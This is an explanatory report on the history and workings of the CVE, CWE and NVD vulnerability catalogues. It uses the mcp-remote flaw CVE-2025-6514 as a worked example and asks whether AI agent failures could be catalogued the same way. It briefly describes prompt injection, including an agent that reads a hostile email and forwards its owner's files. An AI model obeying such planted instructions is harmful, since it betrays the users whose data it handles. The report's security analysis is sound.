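# Vulnerability Catalogues for AI Agents: What CVE, CWE and the NVD Teach, and Who Should Run One

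## What a vulnerability catalogue records, and for whom

A vulnerability catalogue is a public list of known security flaws in software and hardware, each with its own numbered entry. Organisations use it to learn which of their systems need repair. Software security depends on three linked references. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, sorts the underlying mistakes into types. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies the CVE records and adds severity scores, product data and other analysis, a step NIST calls enrichment.

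These references developed around conventional software, and AI agents are newer. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or calling other programs. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data over that protocol. Agents can fail in the same ways as any other program, and they are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make the model follow instructions by placing them in text it will read.

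Several organisations already collect reports of AI failures, but they have no common scheme. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form, compared twelve existing reporting systems and found that they differed widely in the reports they accepted and the terms they used to classify them. Some of the confusion comes from four words that people often use interchangeably.

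### Weakness, vulnerability, incident, AI flaw

A weakness is a type of mistake. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as a condition in a component that, under certain circumstances, "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". For example, CWE-78 is the mistake of passing text from outside a program to the operating system as part of a command without first making it safe. The entry isn't specific to one product, and programmers have made this mistake in many.

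A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product that someone can exploit to cause harm. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as one or more weaknesses, present in a particular product, that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. In 2025 researchers found the CWE-78 mistake in mcp-remote, a tool that connects AI applications to MCP servers, and this vulnerability received the number CVE-2025-6514.

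An incident is an event that caused harm or nearly did. If an attacker had used the mcp-remote flaw to take over an office worker's laptop, the takeover would have been an incident. The vulnerability existed whether or not anyone exploited it, and many incidents, such as a lost password or a careless click, involve no vulnerability.

AI flaw is the broadest of these terms. It covers any reportable defect in an AI system's behaviour or security. For example, an oddly phrased request might get a chatbot to write material that its developer forbids. The developer would want to know, even though nobody has broken into a computer and no data has leaked. Longpre and colleagues count anything as a flaw if it allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The second half of the CVE definition has almost the same wording, except that the policy has to be a *security*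 policy. People in the field dispute which AI flaws violate a security policy. Google, for example, sorts prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them in its vulnerability reporting programme, and sends content violations to other channels.

### What a number does that a description cannot

A description tells a reader what is wrong, but it is a poor way to tell whether two documents concern the same flaw. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists the names that twelve organisations were using in 1998 for a single flaw in phf, a phone-book program for web servers. The Bugtraq mailing list called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family", Purdue University's security centre called it "http_escshellcmd", and IBM used the code ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1. Four of the twelve names do not contain the letters "phf", so a search for that term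 would have missed a third of them.

Counting flaws was no easier. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) looked up flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One scanner had 13 checks for NFS problems, all citing the same six public advisories. One database returned 20 results and another returned four. Mann and Christey could not tell how many NFS flaws there were without reading the descriptions and matching them by hand. Without common names for flaws, somebody has to do this for every pair of sources, which means 66 mappings for twelve sources. If all twelve adopt one shared list, they need only 12 mappings, and a thirteenth source adds one more.

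Mann and Christey wanted the shared list to be only a "logical bridge" between databases. This narrow scope makes the list workable across competitors because it only has to identify each flaw. Two companies may disagree about how serious a flaw is, or what caused it, and still be sure they are talking about the same one.

### One flaw from number to fix

The record of CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, shows how the parts work together. mcp-remote is a small open-source program that runs on the user's side of an MCP connection. JFrog (2025), the software company whose researchers found the flaw, explained that applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor could at first connect only to MCP servers on the same computer, and that mcp-remote let them reach servers elsewhere. A hostile server could send a reply that made the user's computer run the attacker's commands, which could give the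 attacker complete control of the machine.

People who find such a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the product's maker privately and publishing once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The CVE Program does not impose its own disclosure policy, but its rules list common elements, including a reasonable attempt to notify the supplier, an embargo while the supplier works on a fix, and an agreed date for going public. The numbering system supports this process by letting a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may assign CVE numbers within a stated scope, reserve a number before releasing any details. JFrog is a CNA, and it reserved this number sixteen days before publication.

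The table lists the main fields of the CVE Program's published entry, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | CVE-2025-6514 |
| Dates | Reserved 23 June 2025, published 9 July 2025 |
| Description | Command injection when mcp-remote connects to an untrusted MCP server, due to crafted input in the server's response |
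| Weakness type | CWE-78 |
| Severity | 9.6 out of 10, "critical" |
| Affected versions | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of the npm package mcp-remote |
| Fix | Link to the code change |
| CISA's assessment | Exploitation: none. Automatable: no. Technical impact: total |

JFrog supplied everything except the last row, which CISA added 24 minutes after publication. The severity figure comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way of rating flaws from 0 to 10. npm is a public store of JavaScript packages. A machine can use the package name and version range to check whether a given computer has the flaw.

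The record links to the fix but does not name the fixed version, which was 0.1.16 according to JFrog. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a page that draws on the CVE record, includes the line "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided", presumably because the page's software found no entry in the field it checks. Someone who read only that line would wrongly conclude that there was no fix.

The CVE number makes it easy to find better information. Organisations still give flaws their own names, much as they did in 1998. OpenCVE lists this one as EUVD-2025-20823 in the European Union's database and GHSA-6xpm-ggf7-wc3p in GitHub's. The scanner maker Snyk calls it SNYK-JS-MCPREMOTE-10734125 in *Command Injection Affecting mcp-remote package, versions &gt;=0.0.5 &lt;0.1.16* (2025). But each of these entries also gives the CVE number, as do GitLab's entry for its own scanner and a notice from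 the software company Red Hat that lists one product as not affected. A team with alerts from both scanners, the Red Hat notice and a list of patches to install can therefore see that it has one problem.

The NVD contributes less. Its copy of the record appeared 34 minutes after the original. GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database that reproduces the NVD's data, lists that copy as "Deferred", which means that NIST has not currently scheduled the record for enrichment, according to its *Vulnerability Status* guide. The severity score and weakness type in the NVD's copy come from JFrog. The copy has no severity score from NIST and no product entry in Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), the naming scheme that many automated tools use to recognise affected products. Since June 2026, the NVD has at least passed on the list of affected versions from the CVE record, as NIST's *National Vulnerability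 Database* page explains.

A catalogue entry needs upkeep after it is published. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw, put the chance for this flaw at around 0.1% or less in July 2025, according to OpenCVE's history. By 5 November 2026, the forecast in GCVE had reached 77%, higher than for about 99.5% of scored flaws. A forecast is not evidence of an attack, and OpenCVE's page does not show the flaw as part of the KEV Catalog, CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Still, the entry "Exploitation: none" dates from the record's first half hour, and it has not changed since in GCVE's copy.

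### Who uses the records

The largest group of users is the people who patch systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that the NVD had about 300,000 unique users in the 30 days before 7 April 2026, and that they downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day. It also found that when enrichment is late, these users have to analyse flaws themselves or turn to other sources, such as commercial products, and critical flaws become more likely to stay open. A missing record is worse than a late one, because a patching team can work around a bare entry with no product data by putting in extra hours of work, but it may never hear of a flaw that has no entry.

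Scanner makers depend most on the product data. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how automated tools compare the CPE entry for a flaw with the products in an organisation's systems. If the entry is missing, a tool that relies on it alone will report nothing, and its user will see the same result as someone whose systems are safe. Snyk and GitLab could cover mcp-remote because the flaw was in an npm package with a name and version numbers, which helped their customers but not users of tools that waited for the NVD's product entry.

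Regulators and government buyers base requirements on the catalogue. US federal civilian agencies have to repair flaws in the KEV Catalog within two weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General. The CVE Program's *History* reports that in 2004 the US Defense Information Systems Agency began to require certain security products to use CVE identifiers. Such rules need an agreed way to name a flaw. Without a record, an official who wants a particular flaw repaired by a particular date has to describe it in prose, as in 1998, before CVE gave flaws common names.

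Researchers start from these records when they want to know which mistakes are common or whether they are becoming rarer, and MITRE built CWE partly from CVE entries. Late records delay this work, and a type of failure that seldom receives a CVE number will look rarer than it is. This could matter a great deal for agents. If flaws in tools like mcp-remote receive CVE numbers while reports of successful prompt injections stay in developers' private inboxes, careless handling of commands, the kind of flaw phf had in the 1990s, will look like the main problem with agents in the public figures.

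CVE-2025-6514 was an easy case because it was an old mistake in a single package, and one new version fixed it. An agent that reads a hostile email and forwards its owner's files may have no such mistake in its code, and its developer may have no fixed version to name. Even the easy case exposed a limit of the existing system, because sixteen months after publication the NVD had not analysed the flaw, which forecasters ranked among the most likely to be exploited. Can anyone build and maintain a similar system for the failures of AI agents?

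## 1999 to 2005: how CVE was created

In the late 1990s Steven Christey, who audited network security at MITRE, was preparing to buy a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks computers for known flaws, but he could not compare the products. According to Route Fifty's *CVE*, an article for the programme's tenth anniversary, one scanner advertised as detecting 400 vulnerabilities covered about as many distinct problems as another advertised as detecting 200. Each vendor kept its own database and counted vulnerabilities in its own way, so a buyer could learn very little from the advertised number.

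Vendors had trouble with this too. In *25 Years of CVE*, Shostack recalls that his start-up lost a lot of time and money working out what its competitors' products were looking for. NIST had sponsored a workshop on sharing vulnerability data in 1996, and most people there liked the idea. But in *Final Report of the 2nd Workshop on Research with Security Vulnerability Databases*, Meunier and Spafford (1999) knew of no public case of anyone sharing such data. Databases were expensive to build, and knowing about a flaw gave a company an advantage over those that didn't. Owners also worried that sharing could lead to lawsuits or help attackers.

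### The proposal at Purdue

At the second workshop, at Purdue University in January 1999, Christey and his MITRE colleague David Mann proposed a public list that would give each known vulnerability a unique name and a description just long enough to tell it apart from the others. They argued that the field should not wait for a good classification of flaws. Chemists had a list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his periodic table, and the list helped them talk to each other in the meantime.

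Other people at the workshop preferred descriptive names that would indicate the kind of flaw. But somebody would have to analyse a flaw before naming it, and the name might have to change if the analysis turned out to be wrong. A number avoids both problems. After the workshop, participants encouraged MITRE to go ahead with its list.

By 28 April MITRE had a draft of 663 vulnerabilities, compiled from scanners, an intrusion detection system (a program that watches for attacks), public databases and a hacker site. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) used the draft to compare two unnamed security tools. The first tool's database was larger, with 340 items to the second's 320, but it covered only 197 of the vulnerabilities in the draft, while the second covered 270. The comparison was incomplete, because some items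 in each database matched nothing in the draft, but it was the kind Christey had been unable to make as a buyer.

MITRE then formed an Editorial Board, which first met in May 1999, to check the draft. The CVE Program says the original Board had 19 members. This probably counts organisations, because Jackson (2000), in *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats*, names 19, while Baker and colleagues list 23 people. Several of the organisations, including Internet Security Systems (ISS), AXENT, BindView and Cisco, sold competing products. Others were universities, the security mailing list NTBugtraq, and the CERT Coordination Center, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The public list opened on 29 September 1999 with 321 entries.

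### A list that competitors could accept

Most of the design follows from the need to get rivals to agree. Mann and Christey doubted that the security community could agree even on how to record the affected operating system. When they tried it themselves, they found that listing every version and patch was unworkable, while the other extreme was four crude groups such as "Unix" and "Microsoft". Every extra data field would give people more to disagree about, so they proposed none. Baker and colleagues called the result a dictionary rather than a database, and admitted that leaving so much out "drastically reduces the direct utility" of the list.

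Users soon asked for additions such as a risk level for each flaw and information about fixes. MITRE refused, according to Martin and colleagues, because the extra fields would have meant more work for MITRE and the Board and put CVE in competition with companies that sold vulnerability databases. Those companies also supplied much of CVE's raw material, so CVE might have lost some of its sources if it had added a severity rating.

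The list had to be free because a name is only useful if everyone can use it. Some of the most complete databases, such as ISS's X-Force, were copyrighted, and only their owners could distribute them. MITRE also claimed copyright in the CVE List, but only to prevent unauthorised changes, and anyone could download the list and pass it on. Baker and colleagues accepted that public discussion of flaws might help an attacker, but judged that the benefits were greater. The list covered only flaws that were already public, which limited the risk.

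The January proposal did not include references to published sources, but they became the third field of every entry, to show which flaw the entry described. In one vote recorded by the CVE Editorial Board (1999), board member Shostack rejected an entry about a program called dtappgather because, if another dtappgather bug appeared, nobody could tell from the entry whether it was new. Martin and colleagues later found that vague descriptions and missing references led vendors to match their own records to the wrong entries. When MITRE sorted 8,400 older reports from ten organisations, it had to set aside 3,900 until the sources supplied more information, generally because the reports lacked references or were too vague.

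### Candidates and votes

A flaw entered the system as a candidate, with a number such as CAN-1999-0067. Board members could vote to accept it, reject it, ask for a small or large change, or register no opinion. Christey, as moderator, then announced an interim decision and allowed a few days for objections before making it final. If the candidate passed, "CAN" became "CVE" and the digits usually stayed the same.

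The CVE Editorial Board's *FINAL DECISION* (1999) shows how this worked for 47 candidates in August 1999. Many of the comments are very minor. Andre Frech of ISS, for example, voted to modify one candidate because its description had no full stop, and he often asked for a reference to his company's X-Force database. CAN-1999-0067, the phf flaw with the twelve names, took from 7 June to 27 August to pass, with four votes to accept and two to modify.

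Candidate numbers also let a company include a number in its announcement of a new flaw without first showing the flaw to its rivals, which a full vote would have required. According to the CVE Editorial Board's *Editorial Board Review Meeting Summary* (1999), the company could get a candidate number privately from MITRE, publish it, and leave the vote until later. At first only MITRE could hand out these numbers, but it later shared the job with many CNAs.

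### One bug or two?

The Board also had to decide when two reports described the same flaw. In December 1999 it discussed rpc.cmsd, a calendar program on Unix systems. Sun had published a bulletin about a flaw in the program in March 1998, and the Board had accepted that flaw as CVE-1999-0320. A second Sun bulletin, published in July 1999, became candidate CAN-1999-0696. Mike Prosser, a Board member, pointed out that the second bulletin matched the first except for some additional patches, and suggested merging the two.

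Christey was not so sure. In the CVE Editorial Board's *rpc.cmsd* (1999), he noted that the older entry described an attacker overwriting files. The newer one described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. These are usually different mistakes, but he found it "weird" that the patches were the same.

The Board needed a rule that different people could apply with the same result. Martin and colleagues report that its main counting rules went through many revisions over a year and a half and settled in early 2001. For two flaws in the same program, they work like this:

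| The two flaws | Entries |
|---|---|
| Are of different types, such as a buffer overflow and unsafe handling of file links | Two |
| Are of the same type, but one is in a version that does not have the other | Two |
| Are of the same type and in the same versions | One, with both flaws in the description |

Under this rule, rpc.cmsd gets two entries if Christey was right about the types, and one if both bulletins were about the same overflow. An analyst can usually apply the rule without the source code, which is why it was chosen, although Martin and colleagues conceded that it was not ideal from an academic point of view. The number of CVE entries therefore depends partly on convention, since two overflows in one program can add one entry or two, depending on which versions they are in.

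A mistake that appeared in several programs was harder to catalogue. During the vote on phf, Stephen Northcutt objected that the flaw was really in the function escape_shell_cmd(), and that other programs had the same problem. Christey wanted a separate entry for each program, and the final entry names only phf. The later rule was to give programs a single entry if they came in the same package and had the same type of flaw in the same versions, and separate entries otherwise. Editors of a catalogue of agent failures would face a similar choice if one malicious text worked against several agents built on the same model. They could record one flaw in the model or one in each agent, and the totals would be very different.

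Some problems were too numerous to list. Dozens or perhaps hundreds of well-known accounts had no password, and Baker and colleagues thought that an entry for each would make the list hard to maintain and search. In 2002 MITRE still had 1,100 of the older reports waiting for further study, many of them about insecure settings like these.

### Why MITRE, and who paid

Mann and Christey wrote in their proposal that the list might need "a single neutral authority" to settle disputes. MITRE was a plausible choice because it was a non-profit that worked for the government and sold no security products. It also had its own use for the list. Shostack drove to its office in Burlington, Massachusetts, to urge the staff to take the idea further. Participants at Purdue had worried that a volunteer database would fail without committed and perhaps paid editors. Several said they would be more likely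 to contribute if an institution such as MITRE, NIST or Purdue's own security centre went first.

The earliest work was for MITRE's internal security committee, so MITRE probably paid for it. The CVE Foundation (2025), which wants to take over the programme's governance, says the US government was CVE's only funder from the start, first through the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST. But the CVE Program's *CVE Sponsor* page lists MITRE among the past sponsors, along with the NSA, NIST and other agencies, including NASA and the tax service. From 2001 to 2005 a council of senior government officials looked for long-term funding. The Department of Homeland Security took over as funder during this period, and by CVE's tenth anniversary in 2009 it had paid for the programme for six years. Because the list was free, CVE had no customer revenue to fall back on if a sponsor stopped paying.

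### The "CVE-compatible" label

A shared list is of little use until products refer to it. MITRE offered vendors the label "CVE-compatible" for products that let customers search by CVE name, and vendors could still use their own names for flaws. In November 1999 MITRE also proposed a stricter level, certification, which would involve a detailed check of each product and possibly a fee. The Board decided that the simple label was enough for the time being, because competitors and customers would notice if a product matched its records to the wrong entries, and MITRE could then withdraw the logo. Board members also decided not to require their own companies' products to be compatible, since some of them could not control their employers' development schedules.

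According to Martin and colleagues, vendors had declared by October 1999 that they intended to make 15 products CVE-compatible, and by May 2002 the number had grown to 81. These were only statements of intent, and MITRE was still testing its formal evaluation in 2002. When vendors shared their databases, MITRE sent back a list matching their records to CVE numbers and another of new candidates missing from their data.

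Vendors still advertised large numbers of checks despite the label. Board members expected them to keep competing over whether their tools had 500 checks or 300, even with CVE as a standard. But customers could now ask which CVE entries a tool covered and compare those entries with the software they used.

### What the early critics got right

Some of the sharpest criticism came from companies on the Board. Marcus Ranum, the head of Network Flight Recorder, which made intrusion detection software, complained in October 1999 that CVE numbers were unreadable, and he did not want an alarm to report that someone "just tried the old CVE-1999-0002". In the same message, reproduced in Royds (1999), *Re*, he pointed out that vendors would not want to reveal checks that their competitors lacked, and that his team would need more than 500 items added to CVE before it could switch. He expected other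 vendors to "wait and see". Bill Royds added that the Board had no ordinary users.

ISS had more to lose from CVE, since it owned the X-Force database. Doty (1999), in *RE*, wrote on the company's behalf that CVE would not replace X-Force soon. Customers liked to ask for lists such as all the high-risk flaws that might affect Solaris, and CVE lacked the data and structure to answer. He still thought a common tag was "a pretty decent win".

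Doty and Ranum were right that customers wanted the missing information, and NIST later supplied much of it through the NVD. Royds also had a point, and in November the Board listed end users among the gaps in its membership. But the critics overestimated how much the gaps would slow adoption. The CVE Program's *1999 News & Events (Archive)* (1999) shows that ISS added CVE numbers to X-Force on 29 November, less than six weeks after Doty's message. By 2001 Ranum had changed his mind, and the mailing list Information Security News circulated an article in which he called a common language for these products "critical".

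A later critic, jericho, objects in *"The History of CVE" and A Couple of Objections* to the idea that CVE filled an empty space, because people had been keeping vulnerability databases since 1973. Those databases did exist, and Mann and Christey knew of several, but they complained that none was complete, public and independent of any one product's point of view. The criticism of CVE's own coverage is harder to answer. MITRE had turned only about 900 of the 8,400 older reports into candidates by September 2001, and jericho has asked it to publish the full set so that others can check what it left out.

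Voting became a burden as the list grew. In May 2002 CVE had 2,032 accepted entries and 2,325 candidates awaiting approval. Martin and colleagues worried that some real flaws would never collect enough votes. Each approval also meant vendors had to change "CAN" to "CVE" in their own databases, and customers who searched for the old number might find nothing. The programme dropped the candidate status in 2005, according to *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. After that, each new flaw had a CVE number from the start.

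## 1999 to 2015: how the NVD and CWE were added

An administrator of a Solaris server could not use the early CVE List alone to find every flaw that affected the server or to decide which to fix first. NIST began supplying the missing information within a year of the list's launch. A few years later, MITRE's work on the entries led to a classification of the mistakes behind the flaws.

### ICAT, an index to the list

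Peter Mell, a computer scientist at NIST, began work on a catalogue of attacks in about 1998 and rebuilt it around CVE names once they existed. The catalogue kept the name ICAT, although the words the acronym stood for no longer described it. *Identifying Critical Patches With ICAT* (Mell, 2000) described an index of 700 important vulnerabilities, too many for an administrator to review by hand.

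ICAT made the list searchable. In Mell's example, an administrator who searched for "solaris 2.5" got at least 98 results, and could then use menus to keep only high-severity flaws that an attacker could exploit from another computer. Other menus covered the type of mistake, the kind of damage and the vendor. These filters required somebody at NIST to look up or judge these details for every entry.

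ICAT only summarised each flaw and linked to fuller advisories elsewhere, so Mell did not call it a vulnerability database. In a later post to the Bugtraq mailing list, Mell offered the data, including the vendors, products and version numbers for each flaw, as a free download.

### The launch of the NVD

By 2005 ICAT was too slow because NIST updated it every three or four weeks, which Mell considered fine for an archive but "just rotten" for a vulnerability database. The Department of Homeland Security, which had a mandate to inform the public about vulnerabilities, promised in July 2004 to fund an upgrade. Route Fifty's *NIST relaunches database of IT vulnerabilities* (2005) reports that the money was late, so Mell read roughly five programming books and wrote about 90% of the code himself. The money arrived in time to pay for analysts.

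The National Vulnerability Database replaced ICAT in mid-July 2005. It checked for new CVE data every four or five minutes and posted it immediately, and NIST staff analysed it within hours. NIST's *Comprehensive Database of Computer Vulnerabilities Now Available* (2005) reported that the database held almost 12,000 vulnerabilities and that about 300 were being discovered each month, or ten a day, few enough for a small team to read each one.

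Christey, the editor of the CVE List, called the NVD "an excellent extension of CVE" and said many people had been trying to use CVE itself as a vulnerability database. NIST presumably risked less than MITRE by providing such a database, since it could start from CVE entries that were already public.

### What an analyst adds to a record

NIST divides enrichment into five steps:

1. The analyst reads the references in the CVE record, labels them by type and searches the internet for anything else that is public.
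2. The analyst chooses a CWE number for the underlying mistake.
3. The analyst assigns a CVSS severity score. NIST used to do this for every record, but now it generally does so only if nobody else has.
4. The analyst writes a statement in CPE, the product naming scheme, of which products and versions have the flaw.
5. A second experienced person checks the work before publication.

MITRE's *2005 News* (2005) notes a December 2005 report that the NVD had committed to a system for grading severity. NIST started using CWE numbers in 2008.

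NIST's *General Information* (2022) explains that the analysts rely on what vendors, researchers and coordinators have published. They don't test the software themselves, so a vague advisory can leave them with little to work from. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General estimated that scoring and product statements took 80% of enrichment time, with product statements alone taking more than half.

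### Scoring one flaw with CVSS

To score a flaw in CVSS, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions and puts the answers into a formula. The answers are written as a short code called a vector. JFrog's vector for CVE-2025-6514, the mcp-remote flaw, begins `CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L` and continues with the other codes in the table. Version 3.1 of the standard dates from 2019, but earlier versions worked in much the same way.

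| Part of the vector | Meaning for mcp-remote | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N (attack vector: network) | The attacker can be anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| AC:L (attack complexity: low) | The attack needs no unusual conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:N (privileges required: none) | The attacker needs no account on the victim's computer | 0.85 |
| UI:R (user interaction: required) | The user has to connect to the hostile server | 0.62 |
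| S:C (scope: changed) | The damage extends beyond mcp-remote itself | Selects the formula |
| C:H, I:H, A:H (confidentiality, integrity, availability: high) | The attacker can read, alter or block everything | 0.56 each |

The calculation has four stages:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148.
2. Convert this to an impact figure with the formula for changed scope: 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048.
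3. Work out how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835.
4. Add the two figures and multiply by 1.08, which gives 9.594. CVSS rounds up to one decimal place and caps the result at 10, so the score is 9.6.

The arithmetic is exact, but the answers that go into it are judgements. If JFrog had decided that the damage stayed within mcp-remote, the same flaw would have scored 8.8, which is "high" rather than "critical". People who score flaws independently often choose different answers. The score doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw, so it's a poor guide to urgency by itself.

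### Naming one product with CPE

The CPE name for Solaris 2.5, the system in Mell's example, is `cpe:2.3:o:sun:solaris:2.5:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`.

The opening `cpe:2.3` gives the version of the naming scheme. The letter `o` means an operating system, where `a` would mean an application and `h` hardware. The vendor, product and version follow. The last seven fields are for details such as the edition, the language and the hardware the product runs on. An asterisk matches any value.

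An analyst then combines such names into an applicability statement, which can include version ranges and conditions such as "only when running on this operating system". A statement for mcp-remote would cover versions from 0.0.5 up to, but not including, 0.1.16.

All this depends on everyone using the same name. Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and later entries for Solaris have `oracle` in the vendor field, so a tool that searches only for `sun` will miss them. NIST maintains the official dictionary of names. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that even large vendors struggled to write statements to NIST's standard, so NVD analysts had to redo them.

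Some products are hard to name this way. "We have trouble with Linux," Mell said at the launch in 2005, because Linux is a kernel (the core of an operating system) that many distributors package with different features. An AI agent may be even harder to name, since its developer can change the model, the instructions and the tools separately.

### From PLOVER to CWE

Christey had started CVE because he could not compare vulnerability scanners. By 2005 buyers had the same trouble comparing a newer kind of tool, which searches a program's code for security mistakes before anyone uses the program. In *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, Martin, Christey and Jarzombek complained that there was no standard way to describe what these tools could find.

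MITRE already sorted CVE entries into rough groups, but the groups were too broad for this purpose. The buffer overflow group, for example, covered many variants, and a tool that checks code has to recognise all of them (Martin, Barnum and Christey, 2007).

Christey had also been posting a checklist of mistakes to security mailing lists since 2002. He expanded it into the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, or PLOVER, which contained 290 types of mistake in 28 categories, with more than 1,400 CVE entries as examples. According to MITRE (2007), the work included reviewing every issue labelled "other".

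In *PLOVER*, Christey (2006) called the types "WIFFs", for weaknesses, idiosyncrasies, flaws and faults. He chose the odd word deliberately, because people were already using "vulnerability" for bugs, attacks, risks and consequences. The next version, CWE, was going to be the Common WIFF Enumeration, but by its release in 2006 the W stood for "weakness". CWE also drew on several existing taxonomies from industry and academia.

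The Department of Homeland Security paid for this work too, as part of a NIST-led project to measure how well code-checking tools performed. CISA, an agency within the department, still sponsors CWE.

### How the hierarchy works

CWE arranges weaknesses in four main levels, from the most abstract to the most specific. The table shows one branch from top to bottom, including cross-site scripting, a common mistake in websites, at the third level.

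| Level | Entry | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-707, improper neutralization | A program fails to make data safe before passing it on or using it |
| Class | CWE-74, injection | Outside data changes the meaning of a command or other structured text |
| Base | CWE-79, cross-site scripting | A website puts outside text into a page in a form that visitors' browsers may run as code |
| Variant | CWE-80, basic cross-site scripting | The site fails to neutralise characters such as "<" that can begin a script tag |

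The mistake in mcp-remote, CWE-78, is a base weakness in another branch of the same class. Some branches skip a level. In MITRE's *Research Concepts*, for instance, the base weakness CWE-1220 (access rules that are too broad) is directly under the pillar for improper access control.

The base level is usually the most useful for a vulnerability record. The MITRE glossary defines it as detailed enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake. A programmer who learns only that a flaw involved "improper neutralization" doesn't know where to look.

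CWE also arranges the same entries in several ways, called views. The research view, which is meant to include every weakness, groups them by abstract behaviour. Another view groups them by concepts that programmers use, and MITRE borrowed much of its upper structure from older taxonomies to make it familiar. NVD analysts use a smaller selection, CWE-1003.

Many views use categories, which are headings for related weaknesses and do not describe mistakes themselves. People confused categories with classes for years, and in October 2026 MITRE renamed categories "groupings". MITRE's *News &amp; Events* (2026) reports 956 weaknesses in the list, more than three times the number of types in PLOVER.

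### Why it matters that the cases came first

In 1999 Mann and Christey argued that a list of flaws should come before a classification. By the time MITRE drew up PLOVER, it had analysed nearly 13,000 vulnerabilities for CVE. Someone who designs a taxonomy in advance can make the categories neat and separate, but cannot know how many real flaws will fit them. Christey thought earlier schemes had concentrated on high-level theory and did not cover the variety of problems in actual products.

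The recorded cases showed, for example, that "buffer overflow" covered several different mistakes. A programmer could cause an overflow by miscounting by a single byte, by mishandling negative numbers or by never checking the length of the input, and each mistake needs a different fix. "Denial of service" was a worse label, since it describes only what happens to the victim.

Other cases did not fit a single category. In a symbolic link attack, the attacker plants a link where a program is about to write a file, and the program overwrites something else. This usually requires a predictable file name, loose permissions and a gap between two steps of the program, and removing any one may stop the attack. CWE calls such a combination a composite. It also records chains, in which one mistake leads to another. In CWE-680, a number grows too large for its storage, so the program reserves too little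 memory and a buffer overflow follows.

A classification built from reports also inherits their errors and gaps. Christey suspected that many reported cross-site scripting flaws were symptoms of a more serious database flaw that the researcher had not diagnosed. He also thought design mistakes were understudied. According to MITRE, hardware weaknesses were added to CWE only in 2020, after flaws such as Meltdown and Spectre had made them hard to ignore.

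Even so, recorded cases can correct expert opinion. MITRE publishes a list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. SecurityWeek reports that the 2011 edition was based on surveys and interviews, while the 2019 edition used vulnerabilities recorded in the NVD. New weaknesses appeared on the list after the change, though some of the difference may reflect the eight years between editions. A taxonomy of agent failures could be checked this way only after someone had collected many cases and described them consistently.

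### How a free service became infrastructure

Government guidance helped create demand for these references. According to Tripwire, NIST recommended in 2002 that US agencies prefer security tools that used CVE names, two years before the Defense Information Systems Agency's requirement. NIST later combined CVE and CPE in the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a set of standards that lets software check whether a computer meets federal security requirements. Agencies that wanted automated checks therefore needed up-to-date product data, and NIST kept the official CPE dictionary.

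Scanner makers had a commercial reason to use the same data. By 2005, about 200 security products used CVE names, and the NVD gave their makers free severity scores and lists of affected products, so they no longer had to repeat all of NIST's research. CWE spread in a similar way, since NVD records included CWE numbers and code-checking tools could use the same numbers to describe the flaws they found.

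Emily Austin of the security company Censys told Cybersecurity Dive that by 2024 the NVD was "built into vulnerability management tools and processes across many organizations". Caitlin Condon of Rapid7, another security company, said of NIST, "I'm not sure what they owe us." She also said that many people had probably been taking the NVD for granted for years.

NIST seems to have few legal obligations in how it runs the NVD. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General concluded in 2026 that NIST has the authority to operate the NVD but faces no specific requirements for how to govern it or what results it should produce. NIST's lawyers objected that this left out several statutes. One requires NIST to research the "nature and extent of information security vulnerabilities". They said another requires it to set up a clearinghouse for current information, and that other agencies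 have often built databases to meet similar duties. They also cited the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which expanded NIST's role in setting security standards for federal agencies.

The most specific of the laws they cited requires NIST to "assign severity metrics to identified vulnerabilities with open source software". It dates from 2022, seventeen years after the NVD opened, and covers only open-source software. The inspector general pointed out that it does not require CVSS, or even a calculated score. NIST's response was inconsistent. Its lawyers wrote that the law required severity scoring, but in its technical comments NIST accepted that the law might not require a separate NIST score for every vulnerability.

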